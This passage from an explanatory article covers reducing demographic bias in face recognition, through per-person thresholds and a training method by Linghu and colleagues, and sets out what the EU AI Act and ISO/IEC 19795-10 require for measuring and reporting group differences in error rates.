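Setting a separate threshold for each person could provide some of the same benefits without group labels. When someone sets up a phone, the software could compare their face with a stored set of strangers' faces and choose a stricter threshold if many of them score highly. The set would have to include enough people who resemble the owner, and a stricter threshold would also reject the owner more often.

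No threshold can reliably separate genuine pairs from pairs of different people when their scores overlap too much, as ArcFace's do for women. Linghu and colleagues train the network to make finer distinctions within each group. For each training photograph, one version of their method finds the ten most similar pictures of other people from the same ethnic group and pushes their embeddings further from that photograph's. The method uses group labels only during training. In their tests, it reduced differences between groups more than balancing the training data did, while accuracy remained competitive. For a border gate or a police search, such training is a better first step than separate thresholds, because it can reduce false matches without rejecting more genuine pairs.

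### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes remote biometric identification, including police searches for an unknown person, as high-risk. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. A separate entry covers border systems that recognise or identify people but excludes the verification of travel documents, so an ordinary passport gate probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

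For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against those biases. The technical documentation must also give the accuracy for specific groups on which the system is meant to be used. The Act does not set a maximum difference in accuracy between groups, specify how far a head can turn before recognition may fail, or require a formal certificate.

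These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups. According to Linghu and colleagues, it recommends applying one threshold to everyone and computing both error rates for each group. It summarises the inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when all the errors fall on one group. For two groups with error rates a and b, their version of the formula reduces to

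|a − b| / (a + b).

If group B had the looser threshold in the example above, the coefficient for false matches would rise from 0 to 0.92. The coefficient is relative, so rates of 1% and 3% give the same value (0.5) as rates of one and three in a million. Readers therefore need the error rates as well.

The standard, as Linghu and colleagues describe it, relies on measured error rates and does not require a formal certificate either. Testers could apply the same calculation separately to photographs at each head angle to see whether the inequality grows as the head turns. A supplier could also submit certified bounds as more evidence of robustness under the AI Act, but only for the changes and parts of the system that the proof covers.
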